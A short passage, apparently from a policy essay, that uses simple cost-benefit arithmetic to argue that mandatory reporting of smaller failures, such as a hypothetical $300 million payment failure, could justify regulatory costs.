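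Smaller failures are easier to count than disasters. The hypothetical payment failure cost about $300 million, so a rule that cost $2 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented seven such failures a year, even if it never prevented a disaster. If companies had to report these failures, a regulator could check within a few years whether they were that common. A reporting duty that cost $50 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one such failure every six years.
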